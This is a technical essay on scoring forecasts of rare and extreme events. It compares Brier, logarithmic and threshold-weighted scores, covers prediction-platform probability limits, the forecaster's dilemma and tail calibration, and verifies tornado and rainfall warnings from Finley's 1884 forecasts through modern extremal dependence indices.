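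If the weights leave out some thresholds altogether, the score may not penalise a dishonest forecast. For example, a score with weight only between 0.1 and 1 percent is still proper, but a forecaster who believes 20 percent can report 90 percent without getting a worse score. The tester should also fix the weights in advance, because it is easy to choose them after seeing which ones make a favoured forecaster win.

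### The case for the logarithm, and the objections

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, argued that the logarithmic score is the only acceptable one. He required a score to be strictly proper, additive and local. A local score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the observed outcome. Locality matters when a question has many possible answers, because it stops the score from depending on how the forecaster divided probability among the wrong answers. On a yes/no question, every score is local, including the Brier score, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no".

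For most of the small probabilities considered here, the argument for the logarithmic score has to rest on a strong form of additivity, which requires the loss for a joint forecast of unrelated events to equal the sum of the separate losses. Suppose a forecaster gives two unrelated events a 1 percent chance each and both happen. The joint probability was 0.01 percent, and its logarithmic loss is 9.21, the sum of the two separate losses of 4.605. The Brier loss depends on whether the tester counts this as one forecast or two. It is just under 1 for the joint forecast and totals 1.96 for the separate ones.

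This property makes the logarithmic score a measure of evidence. The difference between two forecasters' total losses is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole record. In the example with one event in 100 questions, Ann's lead of 1.41 means that her forecasts gave the record about four times the probability that Bob's did. A Brier difference of 0.0081 cannot be interpreted this way. This connection to evidence is a strong reason to use the logarithmic score when deciding whose small probabilities to believe. I would not put much weight on a uniqueness theorem without it.

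The main objection to the logarithmic score is that it gives an infinite loss to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, as the Korean solar flare forecasts did. Even with 9,999 other forecasts exactly right, that forecaster finishes behind someone who said 50 percent every time. An infinite loss is fair if the forecaster literally meant that the event was impossible, since that amounts to accepting a bet at any odds, but it is a poor way to treat a typing error or a habit of rounding 0.3 percent down to zero.

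Probabilities slightly above zero cause a milder version of the problem. If an event given a one-in-a-million chance happens, the logarithmic penalty is 13.8, about the same as the total for 20 questions answered with 50 percent. A large penalty may also be due to bad luck. If Bob correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 0.1 percent chance, there is still a 9.5 percent chance that at least one happens. If none happens, his total penalty is 0.90 lower than that of Ann, who gives each event a 1 percent chance, but if one happens, his is 1.41 higher.

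In a contest over rare events alone, the ranking depends on single outcomes under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. One event cancels Bob's gains from 181 questions without an event on the Brier score and from 254 on the logarithmic score. When the record also includes more common events, the Brier score prevents a large loss on one rare event from outweighing everything else, but the record then contains little information about rare events. A tester can get around this by scoring the small probabilities separately with the logarithmic score and checking whether the ranking stays the same when the largest loss is left out.

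### The lowest probabilities that platforms accept

Forecasting platforms that use the logarithmic score have to prevent infinite losses, usually by forbidding extreme forecasts. Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1 to 99.9 percent on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. For forecasts of quantities, according to its *Scores FAQ*, the site instead adds a thin uniform layer to every distribution so that no outcome in the range has a density of zero.

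Even with these limits, a bad miss loses many points. Metaculus rescales the logarithmic score so that 50 percent earns 0 points and a perfect forecast earns 100. At a single moment, a forecast of 0.1 percent for an event that happens scores −897, while the average score on yes/no questions was +13 as of November 2023. One such miss cancels about 69 average results. Lowering a forecast from 1 percent to 0.1 percent gains 1.3 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 332 if it does. The penalty can be smaller because Metaculus averages scores over the scheduled life of a question and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. If the event happens halfway through, a forecaster who had said 0.1 percent from the start gets about −448.

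The Brier score needs no such limit. GJ Open, a public forecasting site, uses Brier's original version, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives 2 as the worst possible score. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that happens scores 2, and someone who gives it 1 percent scores 1.96. This small difference keeps the rankings stable but gives forecasters little reason to think carefully about whether they mean 1 percent or zero.

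A lower limit also changes what a forecast at the limit means. Under any strictly proper score, the expected loss grows as the stated probability moves away from the forecaster's belief in either direction. On Metaculus, forecasters therefore do best by entering 0.1 percent whether they believe the probability is 0.1 percent or one in a million. A tester has to read these entries as "0.1 percent or less". If events with these entries happen only 0.02 percent of the time, that doesn't show that the forecasters' beliefs were too high.

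The limit can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster believes that certain events have a one in a million chance, but they happen 0.1 percent of the time. The forecaster enters 0.1 percent and looks calibrated, although their real belief is too low by a factor of a thousand. The record also provides no evidence about decisions with thresholds below 0.1 percent, because anyone following forecasts that never go lower would buy every precaution that costs less than a thousandth of the loss it prevents, whatever the forecasters really thought.

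The smallest price step in a prediction market determines the lowest probability above zero that the market can show. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so traders read its price in cents as a percentage. Kalshi's *Subpenny Pricing*, an older page from the US exchange, gives a minimum step of 1 cent on all markets. Under the newer rules in Kalshi's *Fixed Point Migration*, the step depends on the market and can be as small as 0.01 cent. Markets on combinations of events use that finest step below 1 cent and above 99 cents. Kalshi says it uses finer steps near 0 and 100 cents because small price differences there are large relative changes in probability, which is also the reason for using log-odds.

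On the rival market Polymarket, the minimum price step changes when the price falls below 4 cents or rises above 96 cents. According to PolySimulator's developer page *Get Tick Size*, the step shrinks from 1 cent to 0.1 cent. The lowest price then implies a probability of 0.1 percent, and moving up one step doubles it to 0.2 percent.

Prices this low are also rough evidence because they may reflect the cost of trading as much as what anyone believes. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured the half-spread on Polymarket, which is half the gap between the best prices at which someone can buy and sell. In the lowest tenth by probability, it was 650 to 900 basis points (hundredths of a percent), about ten times as wide as for US shares. Dubach thinks a shortage of traders willing to quote prices is a likelier cause than a taste for long shots.

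## Judging forecasts of extremes without selecting on the outcome

After a financial crisis or a destructive storm, people ask who saw it coming. Judging forecasters this way favours anyone who predicts disaster all the time. Forecasters who honestly give a rare disaster a small probability look bad, because the public checks forecasts only after disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this problem the forecaster's dilemma in their paper of that name. The paper's examples include the press attention for economists who had predicted the 2008 crisis and the trial of Italian scientists over the L'Aquila earthquake.

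### A simulation with a deliberately bad forecaster

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes in two steps. They drew a signal μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then drew the outcome Y from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. Taken together, the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1. Three forecasters each give a full distribution for Y:

- The perfect forecaster knows μ and gives the correct distribution, centred on μ with variance 2/3.
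- The unconditional forecaster does not know μ and always gives the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The extremist knows μ but deliberately adds 2.5 to it.

The extremist is a terrible forecaster. Only 5 percent of outcomes exceed 1.64, but the extremist's average probability for this is about 80 percent.

The usual score for a whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less. Every threshold z then defines a yes/no question with its own Brier score, and the CRPS adds these up over all thresholds:

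CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the units are those of the quantity itself. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one value, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. The logarithmic score also extends to distributions, as −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes | Log score, all cases | Log score, largest 5% |
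|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist comes last by a wide margin over all cases, but first under both scores on the largest 5 percent of outcomes.

The reason is that most of a very large outcome is noise. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06, and only a third of that comes from the signal. In these cases the perfect forecaster's central value therefore averages about 0.69, which is 1.37 too low, while the extremist's averages about 3.19, which is 1.13 too high. The perfect forecaster made no mistake, since nobody could have known that the noise would be large.

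If the signal were stronger, the perfect forecaster would also do well on extreme outcomes. The extremist beats the perfect forecaster on the top 5 percent of outcomes, measured by squared error, only when noise makes up more than about 61 percent of the variance. Lerch and colleagues suggest that economic outcomes and earthquakes may be hard enough to predict for this to matter.

There is some evidence that selecting on the outcome matters in practice. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang (2010), who studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. The forecasters who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall, and Denrell and Fang concluded that correctly predicting a rare extreme can be a sign of poor judgement.

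### Selecting by outcome and selecting by forecast

Scoring only the disasters is an extreme case of giving them more weight, and any such weighting spoils a proper score. Take a yes/no event with a true chance q. Suppose the tester multiplies the Brier score by a when the event happens and by b when it does not. A forecaster who states p expects a score of

aq(1 − p)² + b(1 − q)p²,

which is smallest at

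p = aq / [aq + b(1 − q)].

This equals q only if a = b (or if q is 0 or 1). If the true chance is 1 percent and the tester weights errors on events 99 times as heavily as errors on non-events, the best-scoring forecast is 50 percent. If the tester ignores the cases without an event, b is zero and the best-scoring forecast is always 100 percent.

Weighting a proper score by the outcome also rewards the wrong forecast when forecasts are full distributions. If the true density is g and the tester multiplies the score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the forecast with the best expected score has a density proportional to w(y)g(y). Lerch and colleagues credit this result to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011). In the simulation, if the tester scored only outcomes above 1.64, a forecaster would do best by keeping the shape of the true distribution above 1.64 and giving no probability to anything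 lower.

Grouping cases by the forecast avoids this problem. If a forecaster is calibrated, then across the cases where their central value was above 2, the outcomes should average the same as the forecasts. The perfect forecaster passes this check, while the extremist's outcomes are on average 2.5 lower than forecast. This grouping uses no information that the forecaster lacked. To test forecasts of bank failures, one can therefore take all the banks to which an analyst gave less than 1 percent, or more than 20 percent, and count how many failed. Taking only the failed banks and looking up their forecasts would favour an analyst who had predicted failure for every bank.

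### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A tester who cares mainly about extremes can still emphasize them, as long as every case stays in the record. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed, puts the weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here w depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome. This is the same idea as weighting decision thresholds for yes/no forecasts. If w(z) is 1 for z at or above some high value r, and 0 below it, the score evaluates only the upper tail of the forecast. It does so in every case, so a forecaster who puts a lot of probability above r is penalized whenever the outcome is low.

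Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) adapted the logarithmic score in a similar way. Their censored likelihood score is

CSL(F, y) = −w(y) ln f(y) − (1 − w(y)) ln(1 − ∫ w(z)f(z) dz).

With the same weight, the score is the ordinary −ln f(y) if the outcome is r or more. If the outcome is below r, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to staying below r. Weighting by the outcome causes no problem here because the second term scores the outcomes below r.

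Both scores put the three forecasters back in the right order, with r = 1.64:

| Forecaster | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 0.019 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 0.575 | 2.205 |

Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the extremist now scores far worse than the other two forecasters, whose scores are close. The unconditional forecaster's score is about 6 percent worse than the perfect forecaster's, compared with 24 percent under both the ordinary CRPS and the censored likelihood score.

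The threshold-weighted CRPS also has the same weakness as the Brier score near zero, where even a tenfold error in a probability worsens the score very little. Lerch and colleagues describe a version that integrates logarithmic scores instead, which would penalize such an error much more. This version or the censored likelihood score seems better for testing small probabilities.

A weight of zero below r also gives the same score to any two forecasts that agree above r, however much they differ below it. A tester can avoid this by using a weight that rises gradually, or by adding the weighted score to the ordinary one.

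### US inflation and growth

Lerch and colleagues repeated the comparison on real forecasts of quarterly US inflation and economic growth from 1985 to mid-2011. They used four statistical models. Two of them, called autoregressive, predict each series from its own past. The other two, called vector autoregressive, predict inflation and growth jointly with unemployment and a short-term interest rate. Each type came in a fixed version and a version whose coefficients and volatility can drift over time. These are the results for current-quarter inflation, where "high" means above 0.98 percent in a quarter, which was true of about a tenth of the quarters:

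| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, high-inflation quarters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, fixed | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Autoregressive, drifting | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Vector autoregressive, fixed | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| Vector autoregressive, drifting | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The model with the worst score over all quarters has the best score on the high-inflation quarters alone. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which also emphasizes high inflation, ranks the models in the same order as the score over all quarters. For growth, the drifting autoregressive model scored better than the fixed one over all quarters (0.292 against 0.330, where lower is better), but slightly worse on the quarters with very low growth (0.659 against 0.654).

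When only high-inflation quarters were scored, every model also appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, an absurd result of selecting on the outcome. The fixed autoregressive model, for example, scored 0.157 a year ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter (lower is better).

This study has only about ten extreme quarters for each series, too few to determine which model is best in the tail. The differences between models were also generally less statistically significant under the threshold-weighted CRPS than under the ordinary CRPS.

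### Whether weighting makes a test more powerful

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, gives a reason to doubt that a score focused on the tail is better at detecting a bad tail. Suppose the outcomes come from one of two fully specified distributions, and a tester has to decide which. For any given false-positive rate, the most powerful test compares the probability densities that the two distributions assign to the whole record. The logarithm of their ratio is the difference between their total logarithmic scores, so a test that uses the plain logarithmic score comes close to the best possible, and weighting the score can only discard information.

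Lerch and colleagues checked this by simulation, comparing the correct forecast, a standard normal distribution, with a Student t distribution that had the same mean and variance but heavier tails. At extreme thresholds, the plain logarithmic score detected the wrong forecast much more often than the weighted scores did. Most of its evidence came from ordinary outcomes, because a distribution with the right variance but the wrong tails also has the wrong shape in the middle.

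The lemma doesn't cover the usual case, in which both forecasts are wrong and a tester may want to know which is less wrong in the tail. Lerch and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment to favour weighted scores. Each test used 100 outcomes to compare two forecasts that differed only for positive values, neither of them exactly right. When the true distribution had a light tail, tests using the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score picked the better forecast more often as the threshold rose. When the true distribution had a heavy tail, the rate at which they picked the better forecast fell towards zero at high thresholds, and they increasingly favoured the forecast whose tail was far too light.

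This happens because a short record often contains no outcome above a high threshold. The weighted scores then depend only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, and the forecaster who put less there scores better. In this experiment, the heavy-tailed distribution gave a chance of about 1 in 270 of exceeding 5, while the normal distribution gave about 1 in 3.5 million. In samples of 100 from the heavy-tailed distribution, 69 percent would have no outcome above 5, and each of these would favour the normal forecast at that threshold. The weighted scores' apparent success when the truth was light-tailed may have the same cause, since the better forecast there also had the lighter tail.

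A threshold-weighted score emphasizes the decisions that matter, but it can't make up for a lack of extreme outcomes in the data. It makes sense to report it with the plain logarithmic score and the number of outcomes that exceeded the threshold.

### What an average score cannot detect

Even with proper scores and all the cases, a forecaster can get the far tail badly wrong at almost no cost. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that this is true of every proper score whose expected values are finite. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. Mix a small share λ of H into G to get the forecast

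M = (1 − λ)G + λH.

Write S(M, G) for the expected score of forecast M when outcomes follow G. The proof shows that

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The last bracket is a fixed number, so the penalty for giving the wrong forecast shrinks to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, the far tail of M behaves like the tail of H.

A forecast can greatly overstate the probability of extremes with little effect on its expected score. Suppose the true distribution is standard normal, and the forecast gives 99.9 percent weight to that distribution and 0.1 percent to a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The expected logarithmic score gets worse by at most about 0.001, because the forecast density is never less than 99.9 percent of the true density. Yet the forecast makes an outcome above 6 about 2,000 times as likely as it really is. The chance that any of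 10,000 outcomes exceeds 6 is about 1 in 100,000, so a sample of that size would almost never include an outcome that could test this part of the forecast.

Asking forecasters for a single number that describes the tail doesn't help. One such number is the extreme value index, which measures how slowly the probability of ever larger outcomes falls. A mixture of two heavy-tailed distributions has the larger of their two indexes, however small the share of the heavier-tailed one. Suppose a score always rewarded the correct index. The lower index would then score better for the lighter-tailed distribution alone, and the higher index for the heavier-tailed one alone. The difference between their expected scores changes steadily as the heavier-tailed share grows, so the two indexes would score equally well at some mixture. Only the higher index is correct for that mixture, so no such score can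 exist.

This result concerns how a tail behaves beyond every threshold, so scores can still be useful for small probabilities. If outcomes exceed a fixed threshold 1 percent of the time and the forecaster says 0.1 percent, a long enough record will reveal the error. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that quantities such as a high quantile, or the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, are easier to score. But a good average score can mislead when taken as evidence about events much rarer than those in the record. Allen and colleagues showed that using several proper scores together does not remove this limit, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges the limit for recent machine-learning forecasts.

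### Testing calibration in the tail

Allen and colleagues' alternative is to check calibration in the tail directly, through the two parts described earlier: how often outcomes exceed a threshold t, and by how much. For the second part, they take each outcome y above t and calculate

z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

The value z is the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and the outcome. If the forecast describes the sizes correctly, z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the outcomes are larger than forecast and the forecast's tail is too light.

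A single ratio combines both parts. For any u between 0 and 1,

R(u) = (number of cases with y > t and z ≤ u) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

A forecaster is calibrated in the tail if R(u) approaches u for every u as the threshold t rises. R(1) is the ratio of observed to expected events. Suppose 1,000 forecasts each give a 1 percent chance of exceeding t, so 10 outcomes are expected to exceed it. If 20 do and half of them have z below 0.5, then R(1) is 2 and R(0.5) is 1. The events are twice as common as forecast, but their sizes are right. If 10 outcomes exceed t and only two have z below 0.5, then R(1) is 1 and R(0.5) is 0.2, which suggests that the forecast tail is too light. This is weak evidence, because even if the forecast sizes were right, two or fewer of ten events would have z below 0.5 about 5 percent of the time.

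The check on sizes uses only cases above t, so alone it would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. The check on frequency prevents this because its denominator includes every forecast. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist forecaster expected about 80 percent of outcomes to exceed 1.64, but only 5 percent did, which gives a ratio of about 0.06.

Ordinary calibration checks can miss faults in the tail. Allen and colleagues discuss a forecaster who mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random. These forecasts pass the usual check because their errors cancel over the whole range, but the errors may not cancel in the tail. The logistic correction in the European rainfall study had a similar problem. The team had fitted it by minimizing the CRPS, which puts little weight on rare heavy rain. Smoothing the raw forecasts improved their calibration in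 the tail but seemed to worsen it overall.

A forecaster who always gives the correct long-run distribution passes the tail test, so passing does not show that a forecaster can tell dangerous days from safe ones. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the test within groups of cases that share information available in advance. In their simulation, this detected the forecaster who ignored that information. Each group contains fewer extreme outcomes, so this stricter test needs a longer record.

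### Training models to get the tail right

Statistical forecasting models learn by minimizing a score on past data. If a model could represent the true distribution, minimizing any strictly proper score would recover that distribution, including its tail, given enough data. Real models are simplifications, so improving the fit in one part of the distribution can worsen it in another.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* shows this first with simulated data. It mixes two forecasts, one calibrated overall but not in the tail, and the other calibrated in the tail but not overall. The mixture with the best logarithmic score gave 72 percent of the weight to the first forecast and was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail.

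The paper then examines three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 weather stations, mostly in the UK. About 2.5 percent of the training observations exceeded the threshold of 12.5 metres per second. The three types of model tested ranged from a simple formula to neural networks that generate whole distributions. After ordinary training on the CRPS, none was calibrated in the tail, including the more flexible models.

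The remedy was to add a penalty to the CRPS during training. The team tried penalties for overall miscalibration, for tail miscalibration and for a poor threshold-weighted CRPS. For the simple model, these were the changes on later data compared with training on the CRPS alone, where positive numbers are improvements:

| Added penalty | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
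|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall miscalibration | −0.3% | −1.0% | +17% | −10% |
| Tail miscalibration | −4.8% | −1.2% | −187% | +65% |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +0.1% | −14% | +45% |

Penalizing tail miscalibration improved tail calibration the most, but it nearly tripled the overall calibration error. The original error was small, however, and the new forecasts were still reasonably calibrated, with distributions slightly too wide. The penalty also worsened the threshold-weighted CRPS, so forecasts of strong winds got worse by that measure even though their calibration improved.

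The threshold-weighted CRPS seems the better compromise here. It achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in tail calibration and barely worsened the ordinary CRPS. The right choice still depends on the user. A wind farm operator planning daily output needs good forecasts in the middle of the distribution, while an engineer worried about storm damage may accept worse forecasts there to get better ones in the tail. The probabilities that matter most to the engineer are also far smaller than the one-in-forty chance of exceeding the threshold used here.

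## Scoring warnings of rare severe weather

Weather services often issue or withhold a severe weather warning without giving a probability. Such warnings are hard to score when the event is rare, because a forecaster who never warns is almost always right. Meteorologists have argued about this problem since 1884.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He worked from weather maps drawn twice a day and classed conditions in each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. A favourable forecast counted as correct only if a funnel cloud passed clearly within the district in that time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

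| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast of no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6 percent, of his forecasts were correct. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

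The hit rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F, are more informative. H is the share of tornado cases that Finley forecast, and F is the share of cases without a tornado in which he forecast one.

H = 28/51 = 54.9%

F = 72/2,752 = 2.6%

(The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that were false, which was 72 percent.)

Gilbert proposed an index that leaves out the correct forecasts of no tornado, because these are so easy to get right. Meteorologists now call it the critical success index:

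CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 28/123 = 0.23

A forecaster who never warns scores 0 on this index, and one who always warns scores 51/2,803, or 0.02. Gilbert did not think this index was a fair measure of success either, because its value depends on how common the event is. The same formula gives 0.97 for Finley's forecasts of no tornado. Gilbert therefore proposed a second index that removes the hits expected by chance. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, about 1.8 of them would have been hits, and subtracting 1.8 from the top and bottom of the fraction gives 0.22.

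The philosopher Charles Peirce preferred H − F, which is 0.52. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random one the rest, and H − F is the share made by the infallible forecaster.

Users could also have treated Finley's two categories as probabilities. Tornadoes occurred in 28 percent of the favourable cases and 0.85 percent of the unfavourable ones, compared with 1.8 percent overall. These probabilities would have helped anyone whose precautions cost between 0.85 and 28 percent of the loss they prevented. Never forecasting a tornado would have been right more often but would have helped nobody.

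### Why the usual indices shrink

The critical success index falls towards zero as events become rarer, even when the forecasts have real skill. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, explain this with a simple model. Let p be the base rate, and suppose that the forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events. Random warnings then have a hit rate of p, so making the event ten times rarer cuts their hit rate tenfold. The hit rate of a real forecasting system also falls, but more slowly, roughly as

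H = κp^δ,

where κ is a constant and δ is between 0 and 1. Because misses and false alarms are equally common here, the critical success index is H/(2 − H), which shrinks along with H.

Stephenson and colleagues tested this on 6,266 forecasts of six-hourly rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland from 1998 to 2003. They compared the Met Office's weather model with a "persistence" forecast, which assumes that the rainfall of the previous six hours will repeat. The exponent δ was about 0.21 for the Met Office and 0.48 for persistence. This is what an exponent of 0.21 implies, with κ set to 1 for simplicity:

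| Base rate | Hit rate | Hit rate relative to random warnings | Share of forecasts correct | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 6 times | 92.3% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 38% | 38 times | 98.8% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 234 times | 99.8% | 0.13 |
| 0.01% | 14% | 1,445 times | 99.98% | 0.08 |

From the first row to the last, the critical success index falls by more than four-fifths, while the advantage over random warnings grows more than 200-fold. The fall in the index is real, since the system misses a larger share of the rarer events. But it makes the index a poor guide to whether forecasters are better at predicting heavy rain or light rain, and good and bad systems look alike when both score close to zero. The share of correct forecasts has the opposite fault, because as events get rarer it approaches 100 percent for any system that doesn't warn too often.

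Forecasts of extremes could plausibly have real skill, because heavy rain often comes from storms that a weather model can predict, while light rain may fall almost at random.

### Measures for rare events

Stephenson and colleagues proposed measuring how fast the hit rate falls instead of how high it is. Hits make up a share pH of all forecasts, which in their model equals κp^(1 + δ). For small p, the ratio of ln(pH) to ln p therefore approaches 1 + δ. The extreme dependency score (EDS) uses this ratio:

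EDS = 2 ln p / ln(pH) − 1.

As the event becomes rarer, the score approaches 2/(1 + δ) − 1. This limit is 0 for random warnings, where δ is 1, and it is 1 if the hit rate doesn't fall at all. At Eskdalemuir, for thresholds below 5 millimetres, the score settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence. Finley's forecasts score 0.74.

In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson (2011) set out to remove two serious weaknesses in the score. First, the formula leaves out false alarms, so someone who always forecasts a tornado has a hit rate of 1 and gets a perfect score. To get the best expected score, a forecaster should warn whenever the chance of a tornado is above zero, whatever the official rule for issuing warnings.

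Second, the score changes with the base rate even if the forecasting system stays the same. In an example from Ferro and Stephenson, a system with a hit rate of 55 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent has an EDS of 0.59 if the event happens in 10 percent of cases, and 0.34 if it happens in 30 percent. Someone comparing a quiet year with a stormy one could mistake this change for a loss of skill.

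Their remedy starts from another way of writing the same score:

EDS = (ln p − ln H) / (ln p + ln H).

If there are as many warnings as events, the false alarm rate is p(1 − H)/(1 − p), which behaves like p as the event becomes very rare. Replacing p with F gives the extremal dependence index:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

For Finley, this is (−3.643 + 0.600)/(−3.643 − 0.600), or 0.72. A symmetric version adds terms for the cases the forecaster got right when no event happened and the events he missed:

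SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

Finley's forecasts have an SEDI of 0.75. The SEDI stays the same if the tester relabels tornadoes as the non-event and quiet weather as the event. Both the EDI and the SEDI are 0 for random warnings and have a maximum of 1. In the example with two base rates, the EDI is 0.67 and the SEDI is 0.71 at both rates.

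A forecaster can still game the EDI in an extreme case, because it equals 1 whenever there are no misses and at least one correct forecast of no event. If Finley had forecast a tornado on every occasion except one when none occurred, he would have had 2,751 false alarms and a perfect EDI. The SEDI is undefined in this case because ln(1 − H) is infinite, so a tester would at least notice a problem.

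Ferro and Stephenson recommend matching the number of warnings to the number of events before calculating either index. With a rainfall model, a tester can do this by changing the forecast amount that triggers a warning. Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornado cases, but his forecasts had only two categories and so no threshold to adjust. His scores of 0.72 and 0.75 are therefore for uncorrected forecasts. They are also imprecise, with an approximate 95 percent interval for the EDI of 0.62 to 0.82, assuming all his cases are independent.

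The correction also removes information about calibration, so the indices measure only discrimination, as the receiver operating characteristic curve does. The tester has to report the ratio of warnings to events separately. Finley's ratio was 1.96. The Met Office model forecast about 20 percent too many rainfall events at low thresholds and about 10 percent too few above 4 millimetres.

Weather services have continued to use these measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) describes the SEDI as a response to the earlier problems with hedging and the base rate. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), at the Croatian weather service, ask in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)* whether the EDI is also useful for events that are not rare.

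### Probabilities from 50 model runs

Testing calibration directly requires forecasts that give probabilities. Many weather probabilities come from an ensemble, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions. The simplest method is to use the share of runs in which the event happens as its probability. With 50 runs, the estimate can only be a multiple of 2 percent.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 percent and each of the 50 runs has exactly that chance of producing it. In 61 percent of forecasts, no run will produce the event. In 31 percent one run will, and in 9 percent two or more will. The forecasts average 1 percent, but each one is either zero or at least twice the true chance. A user who receives a forecast of zero cannot tell whether the true chance is 1 percent or one in a million.

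The same problem affects forecasts of amounts. If the actual rainfall comes from the same distribution as the 50 runs, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the amounts are put in order. So even with a good weather model, the actual rainfall will exceed the wettest run about 2 percent of the time (1 in 51), but counting runs gives this outcome a probability of zero.

More runs would help, but estimating a 1 percent chance with a standard error of one-fifth of its value takes about 2,500 runs, and estimating a 0.1 percent chance with the same relative error takes about 25,000.

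A solution that takes less computation is to add half an event to the count and one to the number of runs, as the Jeffreys prior does. An ensemble with no events in 50 runs then gives 0.5/51, or about 1 percent. This avoids forecasts of zero but gives every event missing from the ensemble the same probability. Fitting a smooth distribution to the runs can give these events different probabilities, but the results then depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, as they did for rainfall in central Europe.

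### The Storm Prediction Center's outlooks

Human forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, map the chance of tornadoes each day. Lines on the map enclose the places where the chance of a tornado within 40 kilometres is at least 2, 5, 10, 15, 30, 45 or 60 percent, the levels in use since 2006 (Dean, Thompson and Smith, 2018). A 2 percent probability is difficult to check in most fields, but these outlooks cover a whole country every day, which gives many forecasts to check.

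Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, tested 2,922 same-day outlooks from 2009 to 2016. They placed a grid with points 80 kilometres apart over the contiguous United States and gave each point the probability of the innermost line around it, or zero if it was outside all the lines. They counted the event as having happened at a point if the official database contained a tornado report within 40 kilometres of it during the 24-hour forecast day.

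Such a grid has roughly 1,200 points, so eight years provide about 3.5 million forecasts. Most of these are zeros, but the rest make a large sample. By the normal approximation, it takes about 390 independent forecasts to detect that events given a 2 percent chance happen 4 percent of the time.

The tornado probabilities were too low. Where the outlook gave 5 percent, a tornado occurred nearby more than 10 percent of the time, and observed frequencies were also well above the forecasts at higher levels. Herman and colleagues describe this error as starting at 5 percent, which suggests that the 2 percent category was better calibrated. Same-day hail and wind forecasts, for which the lowest level was 5 percent, were reasonably well calibrated. The main exception was the 60 percent wind category, which was too high.

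Part of the tornado result comes from how the team converted probability lines into grid values. A point just outside the 10 percent line gets a value of 5 percent, although the forecaster may have thought its chance was almost 10 percent. An observed frequency of 7 percent between the 5 and 10 percent lines would therefore not be evidence of an error. A frequency above 10 percent is harder to explain this way, because it is higher than either line.

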